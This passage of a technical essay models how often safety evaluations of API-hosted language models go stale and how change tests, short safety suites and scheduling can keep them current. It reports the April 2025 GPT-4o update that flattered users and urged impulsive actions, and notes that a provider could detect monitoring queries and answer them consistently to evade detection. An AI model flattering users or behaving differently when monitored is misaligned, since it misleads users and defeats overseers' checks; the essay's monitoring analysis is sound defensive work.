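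CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, adds up the evidence from successive tests. After test n, the evaluator calculates

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ))),

where Xₙ is the result, f₀ is its probability if the endpoint is unchanged, and f₁ is its probability if the endpoint has changed. Results typical of an unchanged endpoint keep W near zero. After a change, W tends to climb, and the evaluator raises an alarm when it passes a threshold b.

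An evaluator might sample one tie prompt three times a day. If the endpoint is unchanged and its two replies are equally likely, all three samples match on a quarter of days. If they always match after a change, a matching day is four times as likely after a change as before it, so it adds ln 4, or 1.39, to W. A day with mixed replies resets W to zero. Raising an alarm on every matching day would produce about 91 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a guarantee for CUSUM that the average number of tests before a false alarm is at least exp(b), where b is the alarm threshold. Setting b to ln(3,650), or 8.2, makes that average at least ten years of daily tests, and W passes b after six matching days in a row.

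A lower threshold would give earlier alarms, but more of them would be false. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation that begins at observation 500. With the threshold b set to 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. With b set to 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

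When false alarms are rare, CUSUM takes roughly b/I tests on average to detect a change, where b is the alarm threshold and I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence each test gives after the change. For normally distributed results that shift by one standard deviation, I is 0.5. Hourly testing with at least ten years between false alarms needs b = 11.4, so CUSUM detects the shift in about 23 hours. A Shewhart chart with the same test schedule and false-alarm rate would take about ten weeks. Daily testing with CUSUM would take about 16 days.

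These figures assume independent results with a known distribution, which is optimistic for language models. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classic CUSUM thresholds require knowing the distribution before the change or assuming it has a simple form. A poor choice of distribution can also slow detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normal distributions needed 41 tokens to detect this, while one that learned from data needed 11 to 13 for the cases it caught. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM on log probabilities but did not test it. Anyone who tries it should first check the false-alarm rate on several weeks of records from endpoints that seem stable.

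### What perfect detection would be worth

If the evaluator of the three-endpoint fleet learned of every change immediately, six evaluations a year would give a mean freshness of 0.85 instead of 0.62. The two endpoints that change less often would always be fresh, and the remaining 3.4 evaluations would keep the third fresh 54% of the time, so the mean is (1 + 1 + 0.54)/3. No change test can raise the mean above 0.85, because the fleet changes 8.9 times a year and the evaluator can run only six evaluations.

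Without signals, it would take about 20 evaluations a year to reach a mean freshness of 0.85. If the change test instead detects 90% of changes and raises 0.1 false alarms a year on each endpoint, mean freshness is 0.79, which would take about 14 evaluations a year without signals. For this fleet, such a test is equivalent to eight extra evaluations a year.

Slow detection lowers the upper limit only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82 if every change takes 16 days to detect. The limit does not fall for the endpoint that changes most often, because the evaluator could not have retested it after every change anyway. Hourly testing is still worthwhile because it costs so little.

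### What tests and evaluations cost

Hourly checks with B3IT, the more expensive of the two change tests, cost $2.20 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues put the average at $0.52 a year for the cheaper endpoints in their field study, plus less than a cent to find the tie prompts.

A full evaluation costs far more than a change test. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, ran about 1,000 tasks on each of seven models, averaging 20 turns per task. It estimates the API cost at $50 to $500 per model. These estimates are rough, and the token counts and prices listed beside them imply $875 for GPT-4.1, not the stated $400. *ORBIT* (2026), which tests the safety of groups of agents, spent $40.76 on 50 runs of a coding task with GPT 5.4, or $0.82 per run.

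At $50 to $500 per evaluation, the eight extra evaluations that the change test replaces would cost $400 to $4,000 a year. B3IT would cost less than $7 for all three endpoints. The saving is largest for expensive models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that the hacking benchmark Cybench cost an estimated $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1.

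Larger programmes cost much more than these single test suites. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, and that eight repetitions would cost about $320,000. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

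Usage caps, like budgets, can limit full evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share one rate-limited endpoint before a model's release and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Evaluators with such access have even more reason to avoid unnecessary full runs.

### Why most alarms may not concern safety

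Both change tests react to new hardware or lower numerical precision as well as to retraining. Let q be the share of changes that matter for safety. If the test detects all kinds of change equally well, the share of alarms that follow a safety-relevant change is

precision = λqΔ/(λΔ + ν).

For the endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year, a test with a recall of 0.9 and 0.1 false alarms a year has a precision of 0.95 if every change matters, 0.48 if half of them do, and 0.19 if one in five does. Improving the test hardly helps, because even one that caught every change and raised no false alarms would have a precision of q, the share of changes that matter.

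As with vendor notices, a single alarm is then only weak evidence about whether the old result still holds. If one change in five matters, a 90-day-old evaluation with one alarm still has a 0.80 probability of being fresh. An evaluator should record the result of each retest and use these records to estimate q.

The tests can also miss safety-relevant changes. If a third of these changes affect only a safety classifier, which neither test triggers, a test that detects 90% of the others detects only 60% overall. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and answer them consistently while changing its other replies, although it would risk its reputation if caught. A year without alarms therefore doesn't justify cancelling regular safety evaluations.

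### A short safety suite after each alarm

An evaluator can add a step between the alarm and the full evaluation: a short suite of safety prompts. The required number of prompts depends on how small a change the suite should detect. To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

prompts for each version. The value 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power).

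| Failure rate before and after the change | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

Even a full evaluation can miss a small change in the failure rate, because it only samples the model's behavior. With 1,000 tasks, as in *Risky-Bench*, an evaluator could reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of about 2.7%, but not from 2%. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 tasks, which would cost about $1,900 at *ORBIT*'s price per run. The evaluator also has to collect enough replies from the old version before the change, because that version may not be available afterwards.

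A suite of 280 prompts costs about an eighth as much as one of 2,300 and detects a rise from 1% to 5% four times out of five. It detects a rise from 1% to 2% only about one time in six, so detecting small changes has to wait for the next scheduled full evaluation.

Suppose one in five of the fleet's changes matters for safety, and each of those is large enough for the short suite to detect it 80% of the time. The evaluator uses the earlier change test, which has a recall of 0.9 and raises 0.1 false alarms per endpoint per year.

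| Stage | Runs a year, whole fleet | Share that follow a safety-relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the change test | 8.3 | 0.19 |
| Full evaluation after the short suite finds a difference | 1.6 | 0.79 |

Following every alarm with a full evaluation would exceed the budget of six full evaluations. Running the short suite first reduces the number needed to 1.6, which leaves 4.4 for regular testing. The change test and the short suite together catch 1.3 of the 1.8 safety-relevant changes a year, leaving the other 0.5 for the regular evaluations to catch.

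The short suite saves money only if it costs less than the full evaluations it prevents. If c is its cost, C is the cost of a full evaluation and s is the chance that the suite finds a difference, the condition is c < (1 − s)C. In the example, s is 0.19, so the suite saves money if it costs less than about 80% of a full evaluation.

When a provider announces a new model generation under an old name, the evaluator should go straight to the full evaluation. If there is a 90% chance that safety behaviour has changed, the short suite will find a difference about 73% of the time, so running it first saves only about 15% of the cost, with an 18% chance of missing a relevant change. The short suite is much better suited to an unexplained alarm on a hosting service that often changes its hardware.

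Automated auditing tools, in which one model questions the target and another judges the replies, can serve as the intermediate step. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared two of them and found that SimpleAudit used an average of 422,000 tokens per run and Petri 717,000. Even if all tokens cost $12 per million, GPT-4.1's price for output in the log probability study, a run would cost about $5 with SimpleAudit and $9 with Petri. Benchmarks for agents are harder to shorten. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order, but agent benchmarks by a factor of at most 3.5. Keeping models in order is also easier than detecting a small rise in failures.

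While the short suite runs, the evaluator can mark the evaluation on file as under review, which requires no extra work. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly argues that an alarm may require suspending old statistical guarantees until someone rebuilds them for the changed system.

The short suite should also run sometimes without an alarm, because it can detect changes to safety classifiers that the change tests miss. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a way to space out tests that cost money. The evaluator keeps estimating the probability that a change has occurred and skips tests while it is below a lower threshold. Above that threshold, the evaluator tests repeatedly until the probability either falls back below it or passes an upper threshold, which triggers the alarm.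 In the paper's simulations, this method detected changes much sooner than skipping tests at random. If an endpoint's classifiers change 0.5 times a year and the lower threshold is 20%, the evaluator can wait about five months after a reassuring result.

### A few large evaluations or many small ones

An evaluator can also spend the budget on more frequent evaluations with fewer prompts each. The results are then fresher but less precise. If an evaluation uses n prompts, the failure rate is p and average freshness is F, the average squared error of the figure on file is

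p(1 − p)/n + (1 − F)D²,

where D is the typical difference between the tested version's failure rate and the current one's when the result is stale. The first term is sampling error and the second comes from changes since the test.

The table shows the trade-off for an endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year and a budget of 4,600 prompts a year, enough for two evaluations of 2,300 prompts each. The failure rate is about 1%, and D is one percentage point.

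| Evaluations a year | Prompts in each | Sampling error, percentage points | Share of the year stale | Typical total error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2,300 | 0.21 | 39% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1,150 | 0.29 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 767 | 0.36 | 16% | 0.54 |
| 12 | 383 | 0.51 | 9% | 0.59 |
| 52 | 88 | 1.06 | 2% | 1.07 |

Six evaluations of 767 prompts each give the smallest error, but none of them could reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from 2%. An evaluator who has to show that a provider's model has become worse may therefore prefer larger evaluations. The best number of evaluations also falls if each has a fixed cost, such as staff time for setup. If that cost equals the price of 500 prompts, three or four evaluations a year are best.

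A good change test removes much of this conflict. If the evaluator learned of every change immediately, the same budget would cover 2.2 evaluations a year of about 2,100 prompts, each run right after a change. The typical error would be 0.22 percentage points, less than half the lowest error in the table.

The evaluator can also decide the size of each evaluation as results come in. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuously updated ranking of language models that play games against each other. Its scheduler requests fewer matches between two models once there is enough evidence of which is stronger, and this saved about 62% of matches. A safety evaluator could similarly run prompts in batches and stop once a difference is clear. Stopping early would save less when the difference is small and the failure is rare, because the result stays unclear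 for longer. Checking after every batch also creates more chances for a false alarm, as hourly testing does, so the evaluator would need a stricter threshold at each check.

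## What goes wrong when changes and requests depend on each other?

The freshness figures so far give the share of time that a result is up to date. This equals the share of people who get an up-to-date result if requests are independent of changes, which is doubtful for API models. People look up a model because it has just changed, providers change models because people complain, and a bad test score can lead to a patch that makes the score obsolete. The endpoint figures below are original calculations.

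### How requests turn into time

Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that changes and requests are independent when they replace an average over requests with an average over time, weighted by each page's share of requests. Upadhyay and colleagues take the same step and add that only the individual changes and requests have to be independent. Their rates may be correlated, so the assumption can still hold for an endpoint that is both popular and quick to change. It fails when requests for an endpoint cluster around its changes.

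*Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* (Wolff, 1982) proves the general theorem behind this step, known as PASTA. If customers arrive at a queue as a Poisson process, the share of customers who find the queue empty equals the share of time it is empty. The same holds for other states and other systems, including an evaluation that is either fresh or stale.

Wolff divides time into very short pieces of length h. If requests arrive at rate μ, each piece brings μh of them on average, whatever has happened before. The expected number that arrive while the result is fresh is μh multiplied by the probability that it is fresh at that moment. Adding up the pieces gives μ times the expected fresh time. Wolff then shows that, over a long period, the actual share of requests that arrive while the result is fresh matches the actual share of time it is fresh.

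The theorem requires what Wolff calls lack of anticipation, which means that requests after any time t must be independent of the system's state up to t. Requests may still affect the system's later state. Suppose an endpoint gets 110 requests a year at random, and one in 50 exposes a fault that the provider fixes at once. The fixes form a Poisson process with a rate of 2.2 a year, and the share of requests that find a fresh result still equals the share of time that the result is fresh.

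*Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives a simple example of how the theorem can fail. If each customer's service always ends before the next customer arrives, every arrival finds an empty queue, however busy the server is. An evaluator can benefit from similar timing. If a government agency chooses its models every year on 1 July, an evaluation finished on 30 June will almost certainly be fresh when the agency reads it, even though the same evaluation is fresh for only 40% of the year on an endpoint that changes 2.2 times a year.

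Requests don't have to follow a Poisson process at all. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* proves that the two shares are equal, in a system whose statistics don't drift, exactly when the expected request rate is the same in every state. If the rate does depend on the state, the two shares differ by a covariance, a relation that *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* attributes to Melamed and Whitt. For an evaluation that is fresh a fraction F of the time,

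share of requests served fresh = F + Cov(request rate, freshness)/(mean request rate),

where freshness is 1 while the result is fresh and 0 while it is stale. If people ask more often while the result is stale, the covariance is negative and F is too optimistic.

Real requests do not follow a Poisson process. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, in a trace published under the name of the hosting company Chutes. For most models, the gaps between requests varied more than they would in a Poisson process, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. If these bursts are unrelated to model changes, for example because a customer runs a large job every night, they make the share of requests served fresh vary more from year to year but do not affect its long-run average.

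The trace could also show whether bursts follow changes, because it overlaps in time with the log probability study's monitoring of Chutes endpoints. Nobody appears to have compared the two datasets.

### A surge of readers after an update

New models attract users quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. Usage of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found spikes when companies released major open-weight models.

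Both studies cover models with new names. When a provider puts a new model behind an existing alias, the alias would attract similar interest while its evaluation on file still described the old model. A silent update shouldn't cause a surge at first, because nobody knows about it, but it may cause one later if users notice odd behaviour and look for an explanation. Neither study measured these cases, so the size of the surge in the following example is invented.

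Suppose an endpoint changes 2.2 times a year and receives 100 ordinary requests spread evenly over the year. With 2.3 evaluations a year, as in the best schedule for the three-endpoint fleet, its result is fresh 64% of the time. If each change also brings 30 extra requests, all before the next evaluation, the endpoint receives 166 requests a year. Only 64 of them arrive while the result is fresh, so freshness per request is 0.39.

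*Performance Model for Similarity Caching* (2023) extends Wolff's theorem to requests whose rate depends on the state of the system. If requests arrive at rate a while the result is fresh and rate b while it is stale, the share served fresh is

aF/(aF + b(1 − F)).

In the example, a is 100 requests a year. The evaluation is stale for 36% of the year, and in that time it gets 36 ordinary requests and 66 extra ones. That makes b 102/0.36, or about 283 requests a year, so people consult the evaluation almost three times as often when it is stale.

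Freshness per request depends on how long the surge lasts. If the extra requests tail off gradually, arriving two weeks after the change on average, a few come after the next evaluation and freshness per request is 0.42. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the gains from major releases lasted beyond the first weeks. The more an update brings lasting new users rather than a brief surge, the more evenly requests are spread and the smaller the error is.

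If the extra requests come too soon after a change for any test to be run before them, an evaluator setting the weights shouldn't count them towards μ, because no schedule can cover them. Suppose every endpoint has 100 ordinary requests a year and 30 extra ones after each change. The yearly totals are then 112, 166 and 289, from the slowest-changing endpoint to the fastest. An evaluator who uses these totals as weights gives the fastest endpoint 3.4 of the six evaluations a year, instead of 2.5. Mean freshness for ordinary requests falls from 0.620 to 0.607, about what equal testing would achieve.

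An evaluator who can test within days should instead count the surge. On the example endpoint, a new result stays fresh for 166 days on average, long enough to serve about 45 ordinary requests. If the surge tails off over two weeks as above, a test on the day of the change serves 28 extra requests, compared with 17 for a test after one week and only 4 for a test after four weeks. In the rule that picks the endpoint with the highest V, an announced change should therefore raise V sharply at first, by more than half in this case, and the increase should fade over the following month.

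Demand can also drift over a model's whole life. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of their study had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. A second theorem in Wolff's paper covers this case by letting the request rate vary over time. The share of requests served fresh is then an average over time, weighted by the request rate.

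With such weights, equal gaps between evaluations are no longer best. Suppose a model is available for a year and gets 80 requests in the first half and 20 in the second. It changes 2.2 times a year on average, and the evaluator can test it at launch and once more. If the second test is at six months, 61% of requests are covered by a fresh result. If it is at three and a half months, the share rises to 69%.

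### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given the clearest account of users causing a model change. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

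OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback.

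Users had also helped shape the faulty version, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

ChatGPT users therefore got three changes in less than a week, the last two in reaction to the first. A safety evaluation of the earlier version would have been out of date for about five days, little more than 1% of the year. But during those days people were more likely than usual to ask whether ChatGPT was safe, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using it each week.

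Companies have continued to reverse changes quickly, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with its instruction for shorter answers in Claude Code. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that technology companies pulled new AI features within days that summer, though these were product features, not models.

Complaints that lead to fixes don't violate Wolff's condition by themselves, as the example with one request in 50 shows. The problem is that use comes in phases. Suppose an endpoint alternates between busy phases, with 150 requests and 3.3 changes a year, and equally long quiet phases, with 50 requests and 1.1 changes a year. Evaluations run 2.3 times a year, and each phase is long enough to contain many of them. The latest evaluation result is then fresh 53% of the time in busy phases and 79% in quiet ones, or 66% overall. But three quarters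 of requests come in busy phases, so only 60% of requests find a fresh result. If providers instead avoided changes when use was heavy, the share of requests that find a fresh result would be higher than the share of time the result is fresh.

A more practical problem for an evaluator who tests when complaints arrive is that the provider may react to the same complaints by making a change soon after the test. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. On a Poisson model with that rate, a test on Saturday 26 April should have stayed valid for about ten weeks, but OpenAI changed the system prompt the next day.

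Waiting to run an extra test can therefore be better. For an endpoint with 2.2 changes a year whose next scheduled evaluation is 159 days away, an extra test today gives an average of 102 fresh days before that evaluation if no quick fix follows the complaints, and a test a week from now gives 99. But if the provider fixes the fault during the week, today's test loses almost all of its 102 days. Waiting gives more expected freshness if the chance of a fix within the week is above about 3%.

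Testing at once can still be worthwhile because a fix may take much longer than a week, as it did for the faults in Claude in 2025. A test during the incident may also be the only record of what users were exposed to, a benefit that freshness doesn't measure.

A *Hawkes process*, also called a self-exciting process, builds these reactions into the change model. Every change temporarily raises the rate of further changes. The branching ratio η is the average number of changes that one change directly causes. If changes with outside causes arrive at rate a, the total rate is

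Δ = a/(1 − η).

With a = 1.54 and η = 0.3, the total is still 2.2 changes a year. If a test is run immediately after a change, there is a 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%, chance that a direct reaction to that change will make the test outdated. If most reactions come within a week, the evaluator should wait before testing.

A Hawkes model is hard to fit here because an evaluator would have to estimate η and the speed of reactions, as well as the rate, from very few changes. In the log probability study, eight of the 37 changes were repeats on an endpoint that had already changed. If every endpoint had changed independently at its provider's average rate, we would expect about five repeats, so the excess could easily be chance. The study's day-to-day comparison could also have counted two changes a few hours apart as one. A fixed waiting period after complaints gets most of the benefit of a Hawkes model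 without these estimates.

### Evaluations that prompt a patch

A provider that reads a bad evaluation may fix the problem, and the result then describes a model that no longer exists. Suppose each evaluation leads to an immediate patch with probability p. With probability p the result is never fresh for any length of time, and otherwise it ages as before. Average freshness becomes

F = (1 − p)(ξ/Δ)(1 − exp(−Δ/ξ)).

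Patches thus multiply freshness by 1 − p, however often the endpoint is tested. If p is 0.3, the example endpoint's freshness falls from 0.64 to 0.45, and even daily testing could not raise it above 0.7.

The marginal value of an evaluation shrinks by the same factor. If p is the same for every endpoint, the best division of the budget doesn't change. If p varies, a high p has the same effect in the formula as a lower weight. An evaluator who followed the formula would then test least where findings lead to the most fixes, which is the opposite of what safety requires. The evaluator therefore has to count the value of a fix separately, for example by adding it to the endpoint's weight.

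Testing again after each patch recovers part of the loss. If a repeat test also prompts a patch with probability p, the evaluator needs 1/(1 − p) tests on average for each result that lasts. At the same total number of tests, the rate of lasting results is (1 − p)ξ, and average freshness is

F = (1 − p)(ξ/Δ)(1 − exp(−Δ/((1 − p)ξ))).

This is the previous formula with a larger number in the exponent, so for a single endpoint, retesting after a patch is always better than testing on evenly spaced dates. For the example endpoint with p = 0.3, freshness rises from 0.45 to 0.55 with no extra evaluations. The advantage is largest when the evaluator tests often relative to the change rate.

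The evaluator has to know about the patch, either from the provider or from a change test. The repeat test should also use new prompts, because a provider can fix the model's responses to the exact prompts that failed without fixing the underlying weakness. The original suite would then show an improvement that users don't get.

In practice a patch takes time to write. If it arrives 30 days after the evaluation, the result is useful until then, and freshness on evenly spaced dates is 0.50 rather than 0.45. The evaluator can also send the findings to the provider privately, wait for the patch, test again and publish both results. Readers then get a score for the current model, but they get no warning while the provider works on the fix.

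Nobody appears to have measured p for safety evaluations, and a single case can be hard to interpret. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes a red-team report on the Gemini app's filters, posted on Google's developer forum on 9 August 2026. The report argued that the filters blocked harmless creative work and missed explicit images. About 17 days later, an app update tightened the filters, according to users, though the release notes mentioned only improvements to Google's models. The timing fits a patch in response to the evaluation, but the article gives no evidence of a link, and Google may have planned the update long before.

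An evaluator with a change test could estimate p from its own record. An endpoint that changes 0.86 times a year has a 7% chance of changing in any 30 days, so about 1.4 of 20 published evaluations of such endpoints should be followed by a change within 30 days by coincidence. If the evaluator found six, it would estimate p at about 0.25. Coincidence alone would produce six or more only about 0.2% of the time. The evaluator would need to exclude evaluations that it ran because it expected an update.

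### Why little-used endpoints look stable

In the signal model, each endpoint has its own recall. For complaints, that recall must depend on how many people use the endpoint. If one user in 10,000 would report a fault publicly, an endpoint with 100,000 users produces ten reports, and one with 500 users probably produces none.

Let N be the number of users and c the chance that a user reports a given change. If reports are independent and a single one is enough for the evaluator to notice, recall is

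λ = 1 − exp(−cN).

The table uses c = 1/10,000 and three endpoints that each change 2.2 times a year. The last column gives the probability that an evaluation is still fresh after 90 days without complaints. If we didn't know whether there had been any complaints, that probability would be 0.58.

| Users | Expected reports of each change | Recall | Changes a year that complaints reveal | Freshness after 90 quiet days |
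|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | Above 0.99 | 2.2 | Above 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

An evaluator who estimated change rates from complaints alone would conclude that the smallest endpoint changes once every nine years. An evaluator who knew the true rate but assumed a recall of 0.5 for every endpoint would overestimate the chance that the smallest endpoint's result is fresh, at 0.76 instead of 0.60. If μ counts user queries, this mistake matters little because the endpoint has few of them. It matters more if the evaluator weights by possible harm and the 500 users include a hospital or a government department.

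A large number of requests doesn't guarantee a large number of users who might complain. Nixon and colleagues found that most models in their trace, including many heavily used ones, got most of their traffic from relatively few users. The GPT-4o case also suggests that the number of users matters. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. The problem became clear within two days of everyone getting it. The comparison is imperfect, because the small trial relied on ratings and usage patterns rather than public complaints.

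Complaints also rise when traffic does, and dividing complaints by traffic corrects for this. Suppose a busy endpoint normally draws 20 complaints a week on 10 million requests. One week its traffic doubles and complaints rise to 38. The rate has fallen slightly, from 2.0 to 1.9 complaints per million requests, so there is no reason to retest. The raw count alone would look like strong evidence of a change, because at a constant average of 20, a week with 38 or more complaints would happen by chance less than once in a thousand weeks.

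The evaluator needs an outside measure of traffic for this. OpenRouter, the source of Fradkin's data, publishes each model's daily token count, but only for traffic that passes through OpenRouter. Dividing by the number of people would be better than dividing by the number of requests, because automated agents send many requests and post no complaints. Nixon and colleagues found that users' requests came closer together by early 2026 and suggest that agents may be part of the reason. If so, complaints per request will fall even when people are no happier with the model.

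Adjusting for traffic therefore removes false signals from busy endpoints, but it can't supply the signals missing from quiet ones. An endpoint with 0.05 expected complaints per change will nearly always receive none, and dividing zero by traffic still gives zero. A change test works equally well with 500 users or 500 million, so the evaluator should rely on change tests and regular evaluations when an endpoint has few users to complain.

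### Learning without a Poisson model

Each remedy so far changes one part of the Poisson model. A more general approach is to drop that model and learn from experience how harmful it is to leave each endpoint untested. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (Kolobov, Bubeck and Zimmert, 2020) presents such a method, MirrorSync, for web crawlers.

It assumes only that the expected cost of an old copy never falls as the copy ages. If c(τ) is the expected cost at age τ and the crawler visits a page r times a year at equal intervals, the page's average cost is

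J(r) = r ∫ c(τ) dτ (from 0 to 1/r).

This function is convex, so the crawler can approach the best rates by taking small steps that lower total cost. To choose those steps, it needs to know how the cost grows between visits. Most visits measure the cost at the end of a gap and refresh the copy. In a small share of gaps, the crawler also probes at a random moment, measuring the cost without refreshing the copy. The difference between the two measurements shows, on average, how much a slightly higher visit rate would help.

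MirrorSync can handle some of the dependences above. Its cost functions can have almost any shape, so they could include the growing number of readers whom a stale result misleads. They can also change between rounds of learning, for example because a model loses popularity.

A patch prompted by the evaluation is harder to handle, because the method assumes that a refreshed copy starts with a cost of zero. If patches are immediate and equally likely after every test, they only scale down the part of the cost that grows with age and add a constant, which drops out when the crawler subtracts one measurement from the other. MirrorSync could then still find the best evenly spaced schedule, but it considers no other kind, so it could not find that retesting after a patch is better. The method also assumes that successive measurements between two refreshes never decrease. A brief surge of readers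 breaks this assumption, because the cost of a stale result falls again when interest fades.

The larger problem is speed. Kolobov and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the total regret is at most

3U T^(2/3) (ln(B/(r_min K)))^(1/3),

where U is the highest possible cost, B the total visit rate, K the number of pages and r_min the lowest rate allowed for any page. Each round lasts 1/r_min. For the fleet, with six evaluations a year and a minimum of one every two years per endpoint, a round takes two years. The bound falls below the worst possible result, UT, only after 38 rounds, so it guarantees nothing for about 75 years. A second version of the method updates the rates more often and learned about as fast per update in simulations, but it would still need far more tests than an evaluator can run.

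The idea of a probe is more useful to an evaluator than the full algorithm. A web crawler's probe takes as many resources as any other visit, but an evaluator can use a change test to do much of the same job with far fewer. Running the test every day and comparing the changes it detects with dated records of traffic, complaints and published results would show how often changes follow each of them. All of the corrections above lack this information.

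## What goes wrong when updates are clustered, gradual or timed by the vendor?

The Poisson model assumes that endpoints change independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and that each change takes effect all at once. It also assumes that providers never undo a change and don't time changes around the evaluator's schedule. Each assumption fails for some API models, and each failure calls for a different adjustment to that schedule. The endpoint figures below are original calculations.

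### One decision that changes many endpoints

According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began sending requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026. Six days later it also redirected requests for Mistral-7B and GLM-4.6 to newer models. B3IT's field study found changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud in the same period. A shared cause can therefore affect several models at one host, or one model at several hosts.

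Model removals are even more clustered. Together AI's *Deprecations* lists 132 removals on 40 dates between January 2025 and October 2026, with 24 of them on two days in February 2026. Together had redirected Mistral-7B to one of those 24 models just 27 days before removing it. DeepSeek also groups its updates, and each of its four releases between August and December 2025 upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner.

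A *common-shock model* describes this pattern. Suppose each endpoint changes for its own reasons at rate a, and the provider makes s wider changes a year, each of which affects any given endpoint with probability p. Each endpoint's total change rate is then

Δ = a + sp.

If the evaluator learns that endpoint A has just changed, the probability that a wider change was responsible is sp/Δ. Such a change would also have affected endpoint B with probability p. The news about A therefore multiplies the probability that B's evaluation is fresh by

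1 − sp²/Δ.

With a = 1.2, s = 2 and p = 0.5, each endpoint changes 2.2 times a year and the multiplier is 0.77. A change in A therefore counts against B's result about as much as one wave of complaints did in the earlier example. If A and another endpoint at the same provider change on the same day, a wider change is almost certainly the cause, and B's multiplier falls to 1 − p, or 0.5.

A change on A is thus an unreliable update signal about B that the evaluator can put into the effective-age formula. Its recall is sp²/Δ, or 0.23, and each change on A adds 55 days to the effective age of B's result. If a change test instead shows that A has not changed for 90 days, the probability that a 90-day-old result for B is still fresh rises from 0.58 to 0.66.

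Shared causes make it worthwhile to stagger tests, though they don't alter the average freshness of a fixed schedule, which depends only on each endpoint's own change rate. An evaluator who tests all of a provider's endpoints in the same week learns about wider changes only once or twice a year, whereas one who spreads the tests out learns about them regularly. After a suspected wider change, the evaluator can run the short safety suite on one or two endpoints first. If the cause was new hardware and the suite shows no difference, testing the other endpoints becomes less urgent.

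### Releases on a calendar

Some providers release updates at predictable times. *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* calls web pages with this pattern quasi-deterministic. They can change only on certain known dates, and each date has its own probability of an update. According to the paper, the best time to visit is just after one of those dates, because a slightly late visit is acceptable but an early one is useless.

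Suppose a provider updates an endpoint at the start of each quarter with probability 0.55, which again averages 2.2 changes a year. The evaluator can run two evaluations, six months apart.

| Time of each evaluation | Average freshness |
|---|---|
| Just after a release date | 0.73 |
| One week after | 0.69 |
| Halfway between release dates | 0.53 |
| Just before a release date | 0.33 |

In the first row, the result is certainly fresh for three months and fresh with probability 0.45 for the next three. In the last row, it is still fresh after the first release date with probability 0.45 and after the second with probability 0.20. All four schedules space evaluations evenly, so even spacing alone does not guarantee the best schedule when the evaluator knows the release dates. According to the paper, even spacing is still best if the evaluator knows only how long the gaps between updates tend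 to be, and not where in a gap the endpoint is.

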